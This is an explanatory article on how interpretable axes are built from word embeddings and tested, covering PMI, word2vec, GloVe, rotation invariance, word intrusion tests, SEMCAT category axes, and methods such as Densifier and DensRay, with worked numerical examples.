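# Interpretable axes in word embeddings: how to build them, use them and test what they mean

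## Word vectors and why their raw axes have no names

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, usually a few hundred long. A program learns the table from a large body of text, without a dictionary or hand labelling, and words with related meanings end up with similar vectors. Researchers have used these vectors to tag parts of speech, find names in text and judge the sentiment of reviews.

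Each position in the list is an axis, and every word has a score on it. The table may show that *cherry* scores 0.31 on axis 57, but there is nowhere to look up what axis 57 measures. Researchers have put much work into replacing such axes with ones that have labels like "animals" or "cold to hot". Judging whether an axis deserves its label takes some knowledge of where the numbers come from.

### Counting the company words keep

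Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to linguists of the 1950s and illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it used for something sautéed with garlic, served over rice, or with leaves in a salty sauce can guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* appear in the same contexts.

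The simplest embedding only counts. For each word, a program tallies which other words appear within, say, four places to either side. Here are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia text:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

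Each row is a vector, and every axis has a name, such as "pie" for the fourth. But a full table is unwieldy because it has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most cells hold zero.

To compare two rows, multiply the matching entries and add up the products. The result is the dot product, u·v. It grows with the length of the vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), so common words get large values whatever they mean. Cosine similarity removes that effect by dividing by both lengths:

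cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. On the five columns above, *cherry* and *strawberry* have a cosine of 0.97, although *cherry* has six times as many counts. *Cherry* and *digital* have a cosine of 0.02.

Raw counts also give too much weight to pairs that meet often merely because both words are common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count that chance would produce:

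PMI(w, c) = log [ n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ]

Here n(w, c) is the number of times word w and context c occur together, n(w) and n(c) are their separate totals, and N is the total number of pairs. If we treat the small table as the whole corpus, N is 11,716, the *cherry* row sums to 486 and the *pie* column sums to 512. By chance, we would expect *cherry* and *pie* to occur together 486 × 512 / 11,716, or about 21, times. They occur together 442 times, which is 20.8 times as many, so their PMI is the natural logarithm of 20.8, or 3.04. *Information* and *data* occur together 3,982 times, but their PMI is only 0.07 because we would expect about 3,730 by chance. The PMI of *cherry* and *computer* is −4.64. *Strawberry* and *computer* never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A common remedy is to set every negative value to zero.

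### Squeezing the counts into short vectors

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov's team at Google released in 2013, gets short vectors without ever writing out the big table. In its best-known form, skip-gram with negative sampling, every word has two vectors, one for its role as the centre word (w) and one for its role as a neighbour (c). All the numbers start out random. The program slides a window over the text, and for each real pair it also draws k random "noise" neighbours. It then adjusts the numbers a little to increase

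log σ(w·c) + the sum, over the k noise words, of log σ(−w·c_noise)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The adjustment raises the dot product of the real pair and lowers those of the noise pairs. After millions of such steps, people usually keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process is heading. Gather everything in the objective that concerns one pair, and write x for w·c:

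n(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · (n(w) · n(c) / N) · log σ(−x)

At the maximum the derivative is zero, which gives e^x = n(w, c) · N / (k · n(w) · n(c)). Taking logarithms,

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

With five noise words per real pair, the target for *cherry* and *pie* in the toy corpus is 3.04 − 1.61 = 1.43. Vectors with a few hundred numbers per word cannot match every such target at once, and the objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with one noise word per real pair (k = 1). The objective ended 31.4% away from its best possible value at 100 dimensions and 7.4% away at 1,000.

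GloVe, a Stanford method from 2014, fits vectors directly to the counts so that w·c, plus one adjustable constant for the word and one for the context, is close to the logarithm of n(w, c). It skips the empty cells. *Why So Down?* (2019) reports a finding that these constants closely follow the logarithms of the words' frequencies. Subtracting log frequencies from a log count leaves PMI, up to a constant, so the two methods approximate much the same table, and neither keeps its named columns.

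### Turning the axes

An axis can be any direction in the embedding space, not just one of the columns. If the direction is a vector **a** of length 1, a word's score on it is the dot product w·**a**, which is the projection of the word's vector w onto the axis. Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, with *cherry* at (2, 1) and *digital* at (−2, 1). The first raw axis is the direction (1, 0), on which *cherry* scores 2. On the direction (0.6, 0.8), *cherry* scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and *digital* scores −0.4.

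Scores on different axes are hard to compare until they are standardised by subtracting the vocabulary's mean on each axis and dividing by its standard deviation there. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding. Words for jobs average 0.38 on axis 221 and 0.44 on axis 57, while the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 and −0.05. Job words therefore score about average on axis 221 but may well be unusually high on axis 57, even though their raw scores on the two axes are similar.

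Now replace both raw axes of the invented embedding with new ones, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are also at right angles. Do the same to the context vector for *pie*:

| | old coordinates | new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| cherry (word) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| digital (word) | (−2, 1) | (−0.4, 2.2) |
| pie (context) | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |

The dot product of *cherry* and *pie* was 2 + 1 = 3 and is now 2.8 + 0.2 = 3. The dot product of *digital* and *pie* is still −1, and the cosine between *cherry* and *digital* is still −0.6. But every word's coordinate on each axis has changed. *Cherry* and *digital* both had the value 1 on the old second axis, so anyone naming that axis would have looked for something cherries and digital things share. On the new second axis, the two words are 3.2 apart.

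In general, a rotation is a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, so (wQ)·(cQ) = wQQᵀcᵀ = w·c. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these dot products, so it has the same value for the rotated table as for the original. Differences between word vectors rotate too, so analogy arithmetic gives the same answers. There are infinitely many rotations, and the objective provides no basis for choosing one over another.

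Other changes besides rotation also preserve the dot products between words and contexts. If we double every word's first number and halve every context's first number, *cherry* · *pie* is still 3, but the cosine between *cherry* and *digital* moves from −0.6 to −0.88. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) concludes that embeddings can solve the training problem equally well and still perform differently on tests of word similarity. Rotations don't cause this problem, because they leave the cosines between words unchanged.

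A name given to a raw axis may no longer fit after retraining on the same text. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, twice trained embeddings on the Russian Wikipedia with fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses fragments of words. He took the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis and looked for matching sets in the second run. The raw axes matched poorly, but the leading axes matched far better after he rotated both embeddings to a standard orientation.

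The argument is about the objective, and an actual training run can still make the raw axes differ from other directions. Random starting values may fill a cube, which has corners, and some training procedures set the step size separately for each coordinate. Either could leave traces of structure on the raw axes, but results from Şenel and colleagues suggest these would be faint. They checked how far the extreme words of each GloVe axis fell into any of 110 human-made categories, and the axes scored close to those of a table of random numbers. There were a few exceptions, including an axis that picked out the names of sciences.

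### What "interpretable" can mean

"Interpretable" can mean quite different things in different papers. Most often, it means that a person can name the axis after looking at its top words. A more demanding meaning is that the axis also gives the expected scores to words that weren't used to build it. For example, an axis built from *iron*, *copper* and *tin* should give a high score to *zinc*. It can also mean that the axis affects the output of a system that takes the embedding as input, such as a program that sorts film reviews into good and bad. Testing this requires changing the scores on the axis and seeing whether the output changes.

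An axis that succeeds at one of these may still fail at the others. An "animals" axis could be obvious to any reader and predict new animal words well, even though the review program gives it no weight. An axis whose top ten words are all metals may order the other 50,000 words by something unrelated to metals.

### Spotting the hamster

The usual way to check whether an axis can be named is the word intrusion test. A person is shown the axis's top five words, shuffled together with a sixth that doesn't belong, and tries to pick out the intruder. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) gives the example *windows, microsoft, linux, unix, os*, with *hamster* as the intruder. Anyone who knows these words will spot it, but if an axis's top words have nothing in common, people can only guess.

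Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised the test for topic models, which are programs that extract themes from a collection of documents. The intruder had to be improbable in the theme being tested but probable in another, because people might otherwise reject it just for being rare. To their surprise, the type of model that was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents produced the themes that people found least coherent. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied the test to word vectors, using the top four words on an axis and an intruder that ranked in the bottom half of that axis but in the top tenth of another. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls the test the de facto evaluation of interpretability.

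Raw axes do badly on the intruder test. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave three people sets of five words for each end of all 512 axes of a word2vec embedding. The participants found the intruder 31% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. All three agreed on the right word in 9% of the sets and on the same wrong word in 12%. With new axes from independent component analysis (ICA), one of several methods that look for a better set of directions, they found it 42% of the time. Even a perfect set of ICA axes would reach only about 60%, because most have a meaning at one end only. Participants would solve half the sets and guess a fifth of the rest correctly.

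Because human judges cost money, some researchers compute a substitute. Yamagiwa and colleagues divided the average distance between the intruder and the top words by the average distance among the top words, so a higher ratio means a more isolated intruder. Among four versions of one embedding that differed only by rotation, the ratio ranged from 1.04 to 1.57. As the rotation argument predicts, all four had identical scores on analogies and word similarity whenever the test used the full vectors. Good results on such tasks are therefore no evidence that the axes mean anything. Şenel and colleagues point out that measures of this type are computed from the embedding itself, so they need not agree with what people would say.

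Even with human judges, the test covers a handful of words at the end of an axis. It can show that *windows* and *linux* belong together, but not whether the right label is "operating systems" or "software", or how the axis orders the thousands of words in between.

### The same problem inside language models

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, with one vector per word, so the *shore* of a lake and the verb in *shore up* have the same vector. Today's language models also begin with a static table. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up one vector for each. The model's layers then mix in information from the surrounding text, and the resulting internal states, called contextual embeddings, differ for each occurrence of a token. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared fastText with BERT, a language model from 2018, and found that many of fastText's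 ICA axes had a close counterpart in BERT. On BERT's axis for ships and the sea, two occurrences of *shore* that meant the edge of the water scored high, while the one from *shore up* scored almost zero.

The older methods carry over because an internal state is still a list of numbers. Researchers can choose a direction, project onto it and label it, and the label can be wrong in all the same ways. These errors are easier to catch in static embeddings, because each word has one vector and researchers can check the whole vocabulary. The rotation argument needs more care in a deep network. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) describes a similar freedom to rotate the axes there, provided the random starting weights favour no direction. But many layers also apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and rotating the numbers before that step changes the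 result.

Turning a raw table of word vectors into axes with justified names takes four steps. First, researchers choose the labels and the words or ratings that define them. Second, they apply a transformation that builds an axis for each label or, if there are no labels yet, finds promising directions for a person to name afterwards. Third, they use the words' scores on these axes to sort words into categories or place them between opposites. Fourth, they test the axes on other words, which they must set aside before building any axis because an axis nearly always looks good on the words used to build it.

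## Building one axis for each category from word lists

The most direct way to get a labelled axis is to choose a category, such as metals, list words that belong to it, and use their positions in the embedding to build a direction on which they score high. Şenel and colleagues did this for 110 categories, using a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding to give each word 110 new scores, one per category.

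The categories come from SEMCAT, a dataset built from an educational website's word lists. It started with 168 lists. Those that grouped words by grammar or seemed too specific (one was for Chinese New Year) were dropped, as were words outside the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia. That left 6,559 different words, with an average of 91 per list. Many of the lists cover topics rather than kinds of thing. For example, *cooking* includes *bake*, *oil* and *juice*, and *geography* includes *africa*, *gps* and *sea*. A high score on the "geography" axis can therefore only mean that a word resembles the words on that list.

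### Measuring how far a category stands out

The first step compares the category's words with all other words on each raw axis. Şenel and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less. If both distributions are bell curves, it is

D = ¼ ln[ ¼ (σp²/σq² + σq²/σp² + 2) ] + ¼ (μp − μq)² / (σp² + σq²)

Here μp and σp are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words on the axis, and μq and σq are those of the rest of the vocabulary. The first term depends only on the standard deviations and is zero when they are equal, while the second is zero when the means are equal.

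The 300 axes and 110 categories give 33,000 distances, the largest of which is 0.63. The metals list has the largest total distance across the axes because it is short and its words cluster tightly. The *pirate* list, whose words are scattered, has the smallest. Most of the distance for mathematics comes from a few axes, while the distance for tools and animals is spread over many. When Şenel and colleagues retrained GloVe from different random starting values, they found nearly the same pattern, apart from the order of the axes.

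### From distances to scores

Four operations turn the distances into category scores:

1. Standardise every raw axis.
2. Divide each category's 300 distances by their sum, so that they become weights adding up to 1. Without this step, metals would get much larger scores than pirates.
3. Put a minus sign on a weight if the category's mean lies below the mean of the other words. A distance is never negative, so it does not record which side the category is on.
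4. For each word, multiply its 300 standardised values by the category's 300 weights and add up the products.

Suppose there are only two raw axes, and a category has distances of 0.30 and 0.10 on them. Its words have higher values than other words on the first axis and lower values on the second, so the weights are 0.75 and −0.25. A word with standardised values (2, −1) then scores 0.75 × 2 + (−0.25) × (−1) = 1.75. Unlike a rotation, this transformation changes the angles between word vectors, so the new vectors may perform better or worse than the old ones on other tasks.

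A simpler alternative weights each raw axis by the category's mean on that axis, without standardising anything. A word's score is then its dot product with the category's average vector. But for the job words from the previous section, this method gives axes 221 and 57 almost equal weight, although job words stand out only on axis 57.

### Cars in the middle of axis 133

Şenel and colleagues use the *car* list to argue that comparing means is not enough to tell whether an axis encodes a category. On axis 133, car words average −0.08, close to the whole vocabulary's average of −0.04, but their standard deviation is only 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the vocabulary. Şenel and colleagues take this clustering of car words near the middle as a possible sign that the axis encodes the category.

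With these figures, the formula gives

- spread term: ¼ ln[ ¼ (0.184 + 5.444 + 2) ] = 0.161
- mean term: ¼ × 0.0016 / 0.145 = 0.003

The distance is 0.164, and 98% of it comes from the difference in spread. The mean of the car words lies 0.11 standard deviations from the mean of the other words. If the car words had the ordinary spread, the means would have to be 1.15 standard deviations apart to produce the same distance.

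The distance is a reasonable measure of information, because a word near the middle of axis 133 is a little more likely to be a car word. But the final score is a weighted sum, so it can only rise in one direction along the axis and cannot peak in the middle. Car words are slightly below average, so the weight is −0.164 before normalising. A typical car word gains 0.11 × 0.164, or about 0.02, from this axis. A word three standard deviations below the mean gains 0.49, although there are probably no car words near it. A small change in the car words' mean could also flip the sign. If the mean had been −0.03 instead of −0.08, the weight would have been +0.16.

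This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the paper, and how much it harms the finished "car" axis depends on the other 299 weights. One remedy would be to use the standardised difference between the means, which is −0.11 here and would also fix the problem with axis 221. The published comparison doesn't show whether including spread helps, because it tests the method only against the raw average, which leaves out both spread and standardising.

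### Finding the words that were held back

To test the axes on new words, Şenel and colleagues built them from a random 60% of each list and held out the other 40%. They ranked the vocabulary on each axis, excluding the words used to build it. For a category with n held-out words, they counted how many ranked in the top n, 3n and 5n. They repeated this with ten random splits. The Bhattacharyya weights did clearly better than the averages, and the 25 largest weights per category were enough to beat averages with any number of weights.

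In *Interpreting word embeddings using a distribution agnostic approach employing Hellinger distance*, Ficsor and Berend ran the same test on a publicly released GloVe embedding. With all 300 Bhattacharyya weights, 15.6% of the held-out words ranked in the top n, 33.2% in the top 3n and 44.3% in the top 5n. For a list of average length, n is about 36, so the top 5n is about 180 words out of 50,000, and a random ranking would put about 0.4% of the held-out words there. The axes clearly carry information about words not used to build them, but more than half of the held-out words rank below the top 5n.

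*Soldier* scores high on the axes for jobs, people, pirates and weapons, although none of those lists contains it. A test based on the lists counts all four high scores as mistakes, even though a soldier is a person with a job. But a soldier is not a kind of weapon. The score reflects how related a word is to a list, which is weaker than membership. This matters for tasks such as supersense prediction, where a program must assign each word to a broad dictionary category. With category averages, the scores of *soldier* are more even, so they distinguish the categories less clearly.

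### Grading axes with the lists that built them

Şenel and colleagues also wanted a cheap replacement for the word intrusion test. Their interpretability score checks whether the extreme words of an axis fall into a SEMCAT category. For axis i and a category j whose list S_j has n_j words, it is

IS⁺(i, j) = 100 × |S_j ∩ V_i⁺(λ·n_j)| / n_j

where V_i⁺(m) is the set of the m highest-scoring words on the axis, the vertical bars count words, and λ sets how far down the ranking to look. IS⁻ is the same for the lowest-scoring words. The score of an axis is the best value it reaches at either end for any category, and the score of an embedding is the average over its axes.

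With λ = 5 and a list of 20 metals, we would look at the top 100 words. If 15 of the metals are among them, the score is 75. This standard is lenient, since an axis could score 100 even if 80 of its top 100 words aren't metals.

The table gives the scores for λ = 5, with all 110 lists as graders and with random selections of 30:

| | 30 lists | 110 lists |
|---|---|---|
| random vectors | 4.3 | 5.1 |
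| raw GloVe | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| category averages | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Bhattacharyya weights | 38.9 | 71.3 |

The evaluation in the last two rows is circular because it uses the same word lists that were used to build the axes. Raw GloVe was built without those lists. An axis built to put metals at the top will usually have metals at the top, so much of the gap between 71.3 and 12.0 only confirms that the axes were computed correctly.

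The column for 30 lists allows a rough estimate of how much. All 110 axes remain, but 80 of them are no longer graded by their own list. If the other 30 still average 71.3, the 80 must average about 27 for the overall score to be 38.9. The same calculation for category averages gives about 22. So axes graded only by other categories' lists still do better than raw GloVe, but the Bhattacharyya weights' lead over the averages shrinks from 20 points to about 4. Some of what remains must come from closely related lists, such as *science* and *sciences*.

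The retrieval test fixes the most obvious part of this problem, because the held-out words had no influence on the axes. In Ficsor and Berend's experiments, whole lists scored 65.0 at λ = 5, while 44.3% of held-out words ranked in the top 5n. Most of this gap seems to come from the cut-off, which is stricter for held-out lists because they are shorter. At λ = 2, where a whole list of average length gets about 180 places, roughly the same as a held-out list, the score was 48.8. The comparison is loose, because the held-out ranking omits the words used to build the axes, which leaves less competition for places.

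An axis can pass a test on held-out words and still have the wrong label, because those words come from the same lists and share their quirks. If *geography* mixes continents with gadgets, the test words do too, and an axis that reproduces the mixture will pass. The test also gives little evidence about the 43,000 or so vocabulary words that are on no list. Ruling out other explanations for a high score, such as word frequency, requires separate controls.

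Ficsor and Berend also object to scoring each axis on whichever category suits it best. For each category, they instead find the axis where its distance is largest and take the score there. Raw GloVe still scores only 10.4 at λ = 5. Their version removes the choice of the best category for each axis, but SEMCAT is still used both to build the axes and to score them.

### Distances without bell curves

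The formula for D assumes that the values on each axis are normally distributed. Şenel and colleagues tested this assumption and could not reject it for 255 of their 300 axes, but Ficsor and Berend found only 183 such axes in the released embedding. The assumption clearly fails for sparse embeddings, because most of their values are exactly zero.

Ficsor and Berend replace the assumed curve with a kernel density estimate. They put a small bump at each word's value on the axis and add the bumps together, which gives a smooth curve of whatever shape the data have. They then compute the overlap of the category's curve p and the other words' curve q:

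overlap = ∫ √(p(x)·q(x)) dx

The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln(overlap), so it goes to infinity as the overlap approaches zero. They also try the Hellinger distance, √(1 − overlap), which stays between 0 and 1.

On GloVe, the choice hardly matters, since both distances, with or without the bell-curve assumption, put between 44.3% and 45.3% of held-out words in the top 5n. The new versions should be more useful for sparse embeddings, but the experiments did not test any. The new versions also do not solve the car problem. With bell curves, the Hellinger distance for car words on axis 133 is 0.389 and would be 0.386 if the two means were identical, but the sign still depends on the tiny difference between the means.

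### Building the axes in during training

All of these methods start from a finished embedding. Another option is to impose the categories while the embedding is being learned, as Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) do in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*. They assign each of GloVe's 300 axes a concept from *Roget's Thesaurus*, such as WARFARE or FOOD, and add a penalty to the training objective. For a word w and a context word c, the quantity to minimise becomes

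f · [ (w·c + b_w + b_c − log n(w, c))² + s · (Σ g(w_l) + Σ g(c_l)) ]

The squared part is ordinary GloVe, with f reducing the influence of rare pairs and b_w and b_c as the adjustable constants. Each sum runs over the axes l whose concept list contains the word, w_l is the word's value on that axis, and s sets the strength of the penalty. The function g falls as the value rises:

g(x) = ½ e^(−2x) if x < 0.5, and 1/(4e·x) otherwise

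A word on the FOOD list incurs a penalty of 0.5 if its value on the FOOD axis is 0, but only 0.09 if the value is 1. Training therefore pushes the value upwards, with less force the higher it gets. The penalty also prevents the embedding from being rotated freely, because g depends on individual coordinates.

The lists contain 16,242 words from a vocabulary of almost 288,000. The penalty acts directly on about 33,000 of the roughly 90 million numbers in the table, but unlisted words also move along the axes because GloVe gives related words similar vectors. *Insurgency* and *mujahideen* ended up near the top of the WARFARE axis without being on its list. Sometimes the wrong words move too. The TASTE list includes *polish*, in the sense of refinement, but the training text was all in lower case, so the word had the same vector as the nationality, and *warsaw* and *kraków* rose to the top of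 the axis.

Five people then took a word intrusion test with four top words and one intruder per axis. They found the intruder on 28% of the ordinary GloVe axes and 71% of the new ones, where guessing would give 20%. That is good evidence that people can see what the top words have in common. But it doesn't show that training is needed to achieve this, because the participants never saw axes from a simpler method. The automatic comparison did include two simple methods, which project finished GloVe vectors onto the average of each Roget list or onto 300 randomly chosen words:

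| | raw GloVe | random words | Roget averages | trained-in axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMCAT score, at least 5 words | 29.2 | 47.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| SEMCAT score, at least 10 words | 19.2 | 33.8 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| semantic analogies correct (%) | 78.9 | 2.8 | 12.4 | 80.0 |
| grammatical analogies correct (%) | 64.1 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 63.5 |

The averages do as well as the trained-in axes on one version of the score and better on the other. But training the axes in keeps the vectors useful for other purposes. It barely changes their performance on analogies, which projecting onto the averages ruins.

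These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because this version can give credit for part of a list. With a minimum of five words, an axis scores 100 if five of its top 25 words are in one category. Even projecting onto random words raises the score from 29.2 to 47.6, presumably because one word's close neighbours fill the top of such an axis.

Building the axes from Roget and grading them with SEMCAT removes the direct circularity, but the score still doesn't depend on an axis's label. An axis gets credit for any SEMCAT category that fits, so an axis called TASTE could score well because it fits a list of places.

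### A different concept at each end

These axes use only their upper ends. Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues (2022), in *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts*, introduce BiImp, which gives the lower end a concept of its own. An embedding with 300 axes then has room for 600 concepts. They can be opposites, but most of the experiments pair them at random, avoiding pairs whose lists share words. BiImp changes the skip-gram objective of word2vec, which training tries to maximise, to

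skip-gram objective − s · ( Σ₊ g(w_l) − Σ₋ g(w_l) )

with the same terms for context vectors. The first sum covers axes where the word is on the upper list, and the second covers axes where it is on the lower list. Because g falls as w_l rises, the first sum pushes words up and the second pushes them down. As printed, the two pushes are not mirror images. The upward push fades as a word rises, while the downward push gets stronger as a word falls. This may be why the lower ends score slightly higher.

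In the BiImp evaluation, each end of an axis gets its own SEMCAT score. Ordinary word2vec scores 12.8 at the upper end and 12.9 at the lower. BiImp, with concepts from the lexical database WordNet, scores 36.2 and 39.1 at strength 0.1, and 52.9 and 57.8 at strength 1. The older one-ended method scores 57.5 and 11.4.

Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 cut the share of correct grammatical analogies from 66.6% to 45.6% in a variant that also reserves one axis for gender. Random pairing makes scores near zero ambiguous. If one end of an axis stood for fish and the other for music, *bass* could score near zero because it belongs to both, and *carpet* could do so because it belongs to neither.

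### Letting a language model write the labels

Someone has to compile a thesaurus or a set of school word lists, and its categories may not suit the task. Recent methods have language models propose the labels instead, mostly for whole texts rather than single words. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) makes each axis a yes/no question and uses the model's answer as the text's value on that axis. Twenty-nine such questions predicted brain responses to language better than an older interpretable set of 985 features.

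Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, who cite the SEMCAT work as a forerunner, generate questions for texts of all kinds. They group similar texts into clusters and ask a language model for questions that get a "yes" for one cluster and a "no" for its neighbours. To separate whales and dolphins from sharks and from deer, "Does it live in water?" and "Is it a mammal?" both fail, but a question about echolocation works. They then try each question on sample texts and compute

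quality = share of "yes" inside the cluster − share of "yes" outside it

This resembles taking the difference between category means, but it uses a model's answers instead of word vectors. Having a language model answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million articles would cost about $245,000, so Sun and colleagues train small classifiers to predict the answers from an ordinary, uninterpretable text embedding. The classifiers match the language model's answers 96% of the time and reduce the cost to $41. But each axis now records a classifier's prediction of the language model's answer, so it may not measure what the wording of its question suggests.

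So many axes are also hard to read. On average, two texts in the similarity tests shared 449 "yes" answers. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses far fewer axes by having each one measure similarity to a chosen sample text, but the reader then gets an example instead of a name. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions and arranges them in four levels, from 213 general ones to 13,914 specific ones. A reader can then replace a question about species of flies with one about insects.

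Oda and colleagues checked these replacements with a program that judges whether one statement implies another. For many pairs of levels, the program classified over 67% of the specific questions as implying their general ones. But the same program had chosen the matches, so the check has the same circularity as SEMCAT. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that a more comprehensive human evaluation is needed.

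Labels from a model can also be used in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, condensed hundreds of millions of machine-made tags into more than 33,000 concepts and used them to train Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. A concept layer sits just before the output, so users can calculate each concept's contribution to the next word exactly, and strengthen or suppress it. This meets the requirement that an axis affect the system's output, which SEMCAT axes don't have to meet. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Part of each prediction still passes through unlabeled channels.

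None of this prevents one concept from leaking into another, as *pirate* did for *soldier*. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, study this problem in image embeddings, using 256 concepts that a language model proposed and labelled. If red things in the collection are often round, the average of the red images also points towards "round". Zhou and Gerych therefore estimate all the directions together with a regression, which measures how the embedding changes with one concept while the others stay fixed. This reduced the typical overlap between directions (the root mean square of their cosines) from 0.171 to 0.111. To separate the directions further, they retrained a small network on top of the embedding, which reduced the overlap to 0.057.

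The simple averages were still better at detecting concepts in new images. They scored 0.907, compared with 0.868 for the separated directions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An average for redness can also include roundness, which improves detection as long as the two keep occurring together. The axis that scores higher on held-out examples can therefore be the one that fits its label less well.

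## Learning an axis for one labelled or rated property

A category axis contrasts one list of words with the rest of the vocabulary. For many properties, people can label words on both sides. A sentiment lexicon, for example, marks words as positive (+1) or negative (−1). A program can then find the direction that best separates the two groups and score every other word by its projection onto it.

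### Pulling two groups apart

Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, introduced a method for this called Densifier, which compares labelled words in pairs. If d is the difference between two word vectors and q is an axis of length 1, the two words lie |q·d| apart on the axis. Densifier looks for the axis that maximises

α · (sum of |q·d| over pairs with different labels) − β · (sum of |q·d| over pairs with the same label)

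The weights α and β set the balance between the two sums. *War* and *peace* should end up far apart, while *like* and *peace* should end up close together.

Densifier learns a rotation of the whole embedding space and reserves one of the new axes for sentiment. It improves the rotation matrix in small steps. A step usually leaves a matrix that is no longer a rotation, so Densifier replaces it with the nearest rotation. It does this by factoring the matrix into USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S only stretches, and dropping S, leaving UVᵀ. Training is sensitive to step size because after too large a step, the nearest rotation is practically random.

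When the method works, the axis generalizes well beyond the labelled words. With vectors trained on Twitter, the ten most positive words included *#blessed* and *#happy*, although the training lexicon contained no hashtags.

### From a search to an eigenvector

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, remove the search altogether. Their method, DensRay, replaces each distance |q·d| with its square. Since (q·d)² = qᵀ(ddᵀ)q, the axis q can move outside the sums, and the quantity to maximise becomes

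qᵀAq, where A = α · (sum of ddᵀ over different-label pairs) − β · (sum of ddᵀ over same-label pairs)

A is a symmetric matrix, so it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. Any axis q of length 1 is a mixture of these eigenvectors, with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on whose squares add up to 1. Then

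qᵀAq = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is largest when all the weight is on the largest eigenvalue. The best axis is therefore the eigenvector for that eigenvalue, which standard software computes directly.

In a two-dimensional example, two positive words are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two negative words are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The four pairs with different labels have the differences (2, 0), (2, 2), (2, −2) and (2, 0). The average of their ddᵀ matrices is diagonal, with entries 4 and 2. The two pairs with the same label both have the difference (0, 2), so their average is diagonal with entries 0 and 4. If we use averages instead of sums, A is the first matrix minus the second, which is diagonal with entries 4 and −2. Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), on which the positive words score 1 and the negative words −1. The opposite vector, (−1, 0), is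 also a top eigenvector, so we have to check the labelled words to see which end is positive.

In the common case where there are as many positive words as negative ones and the two sums have equal weight, A reduces to a multiple of ssᵀ, where s is the sum of the positive vectors minus the sum of the negative ones. The top eigenvector then points along s, so the DensRay axis is the line from the average negative word to the average positive word. Dufter and Schütze do not discuss this, but it follows from their formula and helps to explain how DensRay compares with other methods.

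### Drawing a boundary instead

A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for a flat boundary between the two groups with as wide an empty margin as possible. It chooses a vector w and a constant b to minimise

½|w|² + C · (sum over words of max(0, 1 − y(w·e + b)))

where e is a word's vector and y its label. A word adds no penalty if it lies on the correct side and outside the margin. A shorter w gives a wider margin, and C sets the price of violations. The axis is w scaled to length 1, which is at right angles to the boundary.

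In the example above, the SVM also finds (1, 0). The methods part ways when the words in each group vary along a slant:

| label | vector | score on DensRay axis (1, 0) | score on SVM axis (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.71 |
| positive | (−1, −2) | −1 | 0.71 |
| negative | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.71 |
| negative | (−3, −2) | −3 | −0.71 |

The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so DensRay with equally weighted sums gives the axis (1, 0), which ranks one negative word above a positive one. If C is large enough, the SVM uses the second coordinate to cancel the variation that both groups share, and separates the groups perfectly.

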